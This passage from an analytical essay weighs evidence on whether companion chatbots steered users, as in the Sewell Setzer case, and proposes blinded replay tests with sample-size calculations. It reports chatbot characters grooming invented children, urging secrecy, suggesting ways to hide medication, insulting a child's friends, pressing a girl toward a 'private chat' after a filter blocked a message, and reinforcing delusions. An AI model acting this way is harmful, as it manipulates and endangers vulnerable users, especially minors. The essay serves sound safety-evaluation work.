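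A better method would be to divide the chat into steps, each a new theme or an escalation of an old one, and record which side introduced each one. If the character introduced eight of ten steps, it mostly led the chat, regardless of how many words each side wrote. A reader would also have to check whether a step was already in the greeting.

By the end of the chat, about 98 per cent of the words exchanged were the character's, so the model was mostly continuing its own text. A scene can escalate a long way if each reply goes slightly further than the one before.

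### Fifty hours on children's accounts

In September 2025, ParentsTogether Action published a larger test in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, the report that Garcia cited to senators. Adult researchers from the group, working with Heat Initiative, another child-safety organisation, invented five children aged 12 to 15. They picked ten characters for each child, all with at least 5,000 earlier interactions. In about 50 hours of chat they counted 669 harmful replies, an average of one every four and a half minutes. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech.

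The researchers first talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, giving the child's age within the first five minutes. They then kept the characters they considered "generative", meaning ones that offered ideas, suggested topics and asked questions, and only 26 went on to longer chats. The first round would have taken 12.5 hours, so about three-quarters of the total time went to characters chosen partly because they took the initiative. The results therefore can't show how often an ordinary character leads the conversation.

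The methodology section also doesn't give the total number of replies or any measure of how often two researchers agreed on a label. Without the total, readers can't calculate what share of the replies were harmful. It would be about 22 per cent if the characters sent one reply a minute, but under 6 per cent if they sent four.

The labels don't show whether a character led or followed the user either, but the conversations described in the report do. When a boy called Amir suggested sneaking his phone into school to talk to the superhero Gwen Stacy, she gave him tips on hiding it. When a girl called Emma mentioned that she took medication for depression, the *Star Wars* character Rey, without being asked, brought up skipping it and then suggested how to hide the pills.

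Eeyore, the donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh* known for his pessimism, told Emma, an invented girl he had just met, that the only two friends who came to her birthday party had come to mock her. Because Eeyore said this to Emma, a single similar remark about Sewell's friends or therapist would be weaker evidence of a plan for Sewell than it would seem by itself, though it would be among the best evidence of steering in his chats.

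No character in Sewell's published chats asks him to hide the relationship, but several characters asked the invented children to do so. In one chat, before any mention of romance, an art teacher character made a 12-year-old promise not to tell her classmates about a private lesson.

After the app's filter blocked a message from a character called Kai, Kai pressed the same invented girl to move to a "private chat" and explained how to do it in her browser. This looks like a change of tactics, and ParentsTogether Action compares it with the way sexual predators move children to places where nobody is watching. However, the chat was already private, so moving would have achieved nothing. People who role-play online often suggest going private, and the model may have copied that habit rather than responded to the filter. Testers could check by comparing how often the suggestion appears after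 a blocked message with how often it appears when nothing has been blocked.

When the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages asking them to come back. Even "Your Homework Helper" sent one, which didn't mention homework. The persona doesn't explain that message, because a homework tutor has no reason in the story to miss a user. But the company's software sends these notifications, and someone at the company must have decided that it should. The notifications are therefore good evidence that the company wanted users to return, but weak evidence about the model.

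The group published its full transcripts, so other researchers could relabel them and record who took each step. Nobody outside the case can do that with Sewell's chats, most of which are still not public.

### What coded chat logs add

Two studies from 2026 examine real conversations instead of tests. Both use chat logs from 19 people whose conversations showed delusional thinking, most of whom had reported being harmed by chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* sorts about 391,000 messages using 28 codes, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model did most of the labelling by scoring how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

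The researchers checked 560 of the labels by hand. They report agreement as kappa, a statistic that allows for raters agreeing by luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The language model agreed with the human majority on 77.9 per cent of cases, but about half of cases would have matched by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.566, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Among the human raters, kappa was 0.613. For one code, whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the model's kappa was only 0.08. The researchers also had to revise their instructions many times before the model could tell role-play from sincere statements. Telling them apart would also be the main difficulty with Sewell's chats.

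After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next few messages. Sewell's published declarations of love follow the same pattern. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, though people in love may simply talk for longer. The chatbots' replies to suicidal messages were as mixed as the ones Sewell received. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

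The second study asks who kept the delusions going. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion and then modelled how earlier messages affected later ones. In simplified form, the log-odds that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion are

α + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂

where *z*₁ is the fading influence of the user's earlier delusional messages and *z*₂ that of the chatbot's own. Each new delusional message raises one of these quantities, which then decays with every reply. The β values measure how strong each influence is, and α sets the starting level.

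The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving in less than one reply. The chatbot's influence on itself was weaker at first but took about two and a half replies to halve, so it built up. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply, while the user's messages raised them by about a quarter. The chatbots also influenced the users, and a model that left this out fitted the data much worse.

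This suggests that a chatbot can sustain a theme for a long time without planning to. If the Daenerys chatbot kept returning to a subject after Sewell had moved on, its own earlier messages would be the first explanation to check. It also suggests that a chatbot without an aim can do more than reflect its user.

The study has limits for this purpose. Where the researchers knew which chatbot the participants had used, it was nearly always GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and the subject was delusion rather than romance or suicide. Human raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages. Mehta and colleagues also warn that their findings about which messages tend to follow which don't prove causation. Their labels describe what a chatbot wrote, not its internal state.

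Still, their method would suit Sewell's records unusually well, because it needs only the labels. Someone with access could label each message for themes such as coming home or suicide and release the labels in order. Outsiders could then estimate who sustained each theme without reading the messages.

### How a replay test would work

A replay test can show what the chatbot would have written if the conversation had gone differently, which logs can't. The tester stops a conversation just before the reply in question and has the model write that reply hundreds of times, then changes one thing in the conversation and repeats the process. Mehta and his co-authors point out that manipulating a chatbot's replies to vulnerable people would be unethical. A replay has no person at the other end, and they recommend replaying real conversations to evaluate chatbots.

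*DelusionEval* (2026) comes close to this. It gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 messages of earlier conversation and measured how often each of 16 behaviours appeared as the history got longer. It has no results for two of the behaviours at the longest settings because none of their samples had that many earlier messages. A ten-month romance would provide enough messages, but anyone writing a substitute for it would have to write a very long conversation.

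Without using Sewell's own messages, a tester could invent a conversation between an adult user and a fictional queen, with no sexual content or real names. It could follow the same course, with a long separation, promises to return, and a last question about coming home right now. The table lists some versions and what they might show. The last column is based on the assumption that the system's replies are aimed at keeping the user attached.

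| Change to the conversation | If the story explains the plea | If an aim explains it |
|---|---|---|
| None | She often says yes | She often says yes |
| A geography tutor replaces the queen | The plea nearly disappears | Some plea to stay or return remains |
| They are friends and nobody has declared love | She is pleased but less urgent | She is about as urgent |
| He has recently written that he wants to die | She may miss the link and still say yes | She tries to stop him, if she makes the link |
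| He says he can't come because his family expects him at dinner | She is sad and lets him go | She tries new arguments or runs down his family |

The dinner version is the most useful, because Sewell doesn't resist in the published exchanges about coming home. It would need to continue for several messages, since a change of tactics takes more than one reply. The tester could write the user's refusals in advance or have another model play the user. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used simulated users based on people's Reddit histories. In one of its conversations, a simulated user imagines a different life that feels more real than this one, and GPT-5 tells him several times how real it seems. That resembles Sewell's talk of shifting, though the model is another company's and there is no romance. But simulated users behave as their designers assume people behave, so scripted refusals would be easier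 to interpret.

The tester also needs to separate the effect of a request from the effect of a word, because a model may repeat "home" after it has appeared ten times in a conversation, even if nobody has asked anyone to come. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) addresses a similar problem with factual questions. It compares users who push the model towards a wrong answer with text that only mentions the wrong answer, and deleting the earlier pressure with leaving it in place and having the user take it back. For the queen, the tester could mention a journey home in passing in one version, have the user say he shouldn't have promised to come in another, and remove the promise in a third. If she keeps pleading after he takes the promise back but stops when the tester removes it, the earlier text explains her persistence.

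The people who label the replies shouldn't know which version they are reading or what the tester hopes to find. Phrases like "my king" would reveal the version, so the tester could mask names and endearments, shuffle the replies and have at least two people label each one using rules written in advance. It would also help to ask people who enjoy writing romantic role-play to write the queen's next line. If most of them wrote some version of "please do", role-play would be enough to explain why a model wrote the same.

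### How many replies are enough

Suppose a tester samples 300 replies and the queen never once urges the user on after he has mentioned suicide. The true rate could still be above zero. If *p* is the chance of such a reply, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

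For *n* = 300, this is 0.99 per cent, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A shortcut is 3/*n*.

A rate below 1 per cent may not be reassuring, because at half a per cent, a user who received 5,000 replies in comparable scenes would get about 25 of the kind being tested for. To lower the upper limit on the estimated rate to 0.1 per cent, the tester would need about 3,000 samples with no such replies, which is still feasible with a language model.

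A large difference between two versions takes fewer samples to detect. If the queen says yes in 60 per cent of 300 replies and the tutor in 40 per cent of another 300, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 either way. With samples of that size, a difference of 3 points would be too small to distinguish from chance.

All these replies would come from a single scene, however, and another scene with the same meaning might give a different rate. It is better to write many scenes and sample each one fewer times, but replies to the same scene resemble each other and count for less than independent ones. If each scene supplies *m* replies and the correlation between them is ρ, then *n* replies are worth roughly

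*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If replies to the same scene had a correlation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, 300 replies split evenly across ten scenes would give about as much information as 31 independent ones. Split across 30 scenes, they would give as much as about 81. *DelusionEval* uses a statistical method that accounts for this kind of grouping, and a replay of Sewell's exchanges should too.

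### If the 2024 model is gone

The best test would use the model that wrote Daenerys's replies, with the app's original settings. Google may have a copy of that model or of a close successor, since Garcia writes that Google licensed Character.AI's models in August 2024, five months after Sewell's death.

Otherwise a tester would need a stand-in for Character.AI's model, ideally an open model from 2023 or earlier that nobody had trained for engagement or safety. If it wrote "please do" in most reunion scenes, that would show that ordinary text prediction is enough to produce the reply. Character.AI's model could still have written those words because it had an aim, but the words alone would be no reason to suspect one.

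If the stand-in rarely wrote "please do", the result would be harder to interpret. Character.AI's training might have made its model more eager, or the stand-in might be worse at romantic role-play. Current models would be especially misleading because many of their makers have trained them to watch for signs that a user is suicidal. If a current model stopped the scene and asked whether the user was safe, that would show that a chatbot can do this now, but it would explain little about why the Daenerys chatbot didn't.

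A tester could learn more by training two copies of the same open model, one on romantic fiction alone and the other on the same fiction plus signals of what keeps people chatting. Running the dinner scene on both would show whether engagement training makes the queen character press the user harder to stay. The result would tell us about this kind of training, but not about what Character.AI did.
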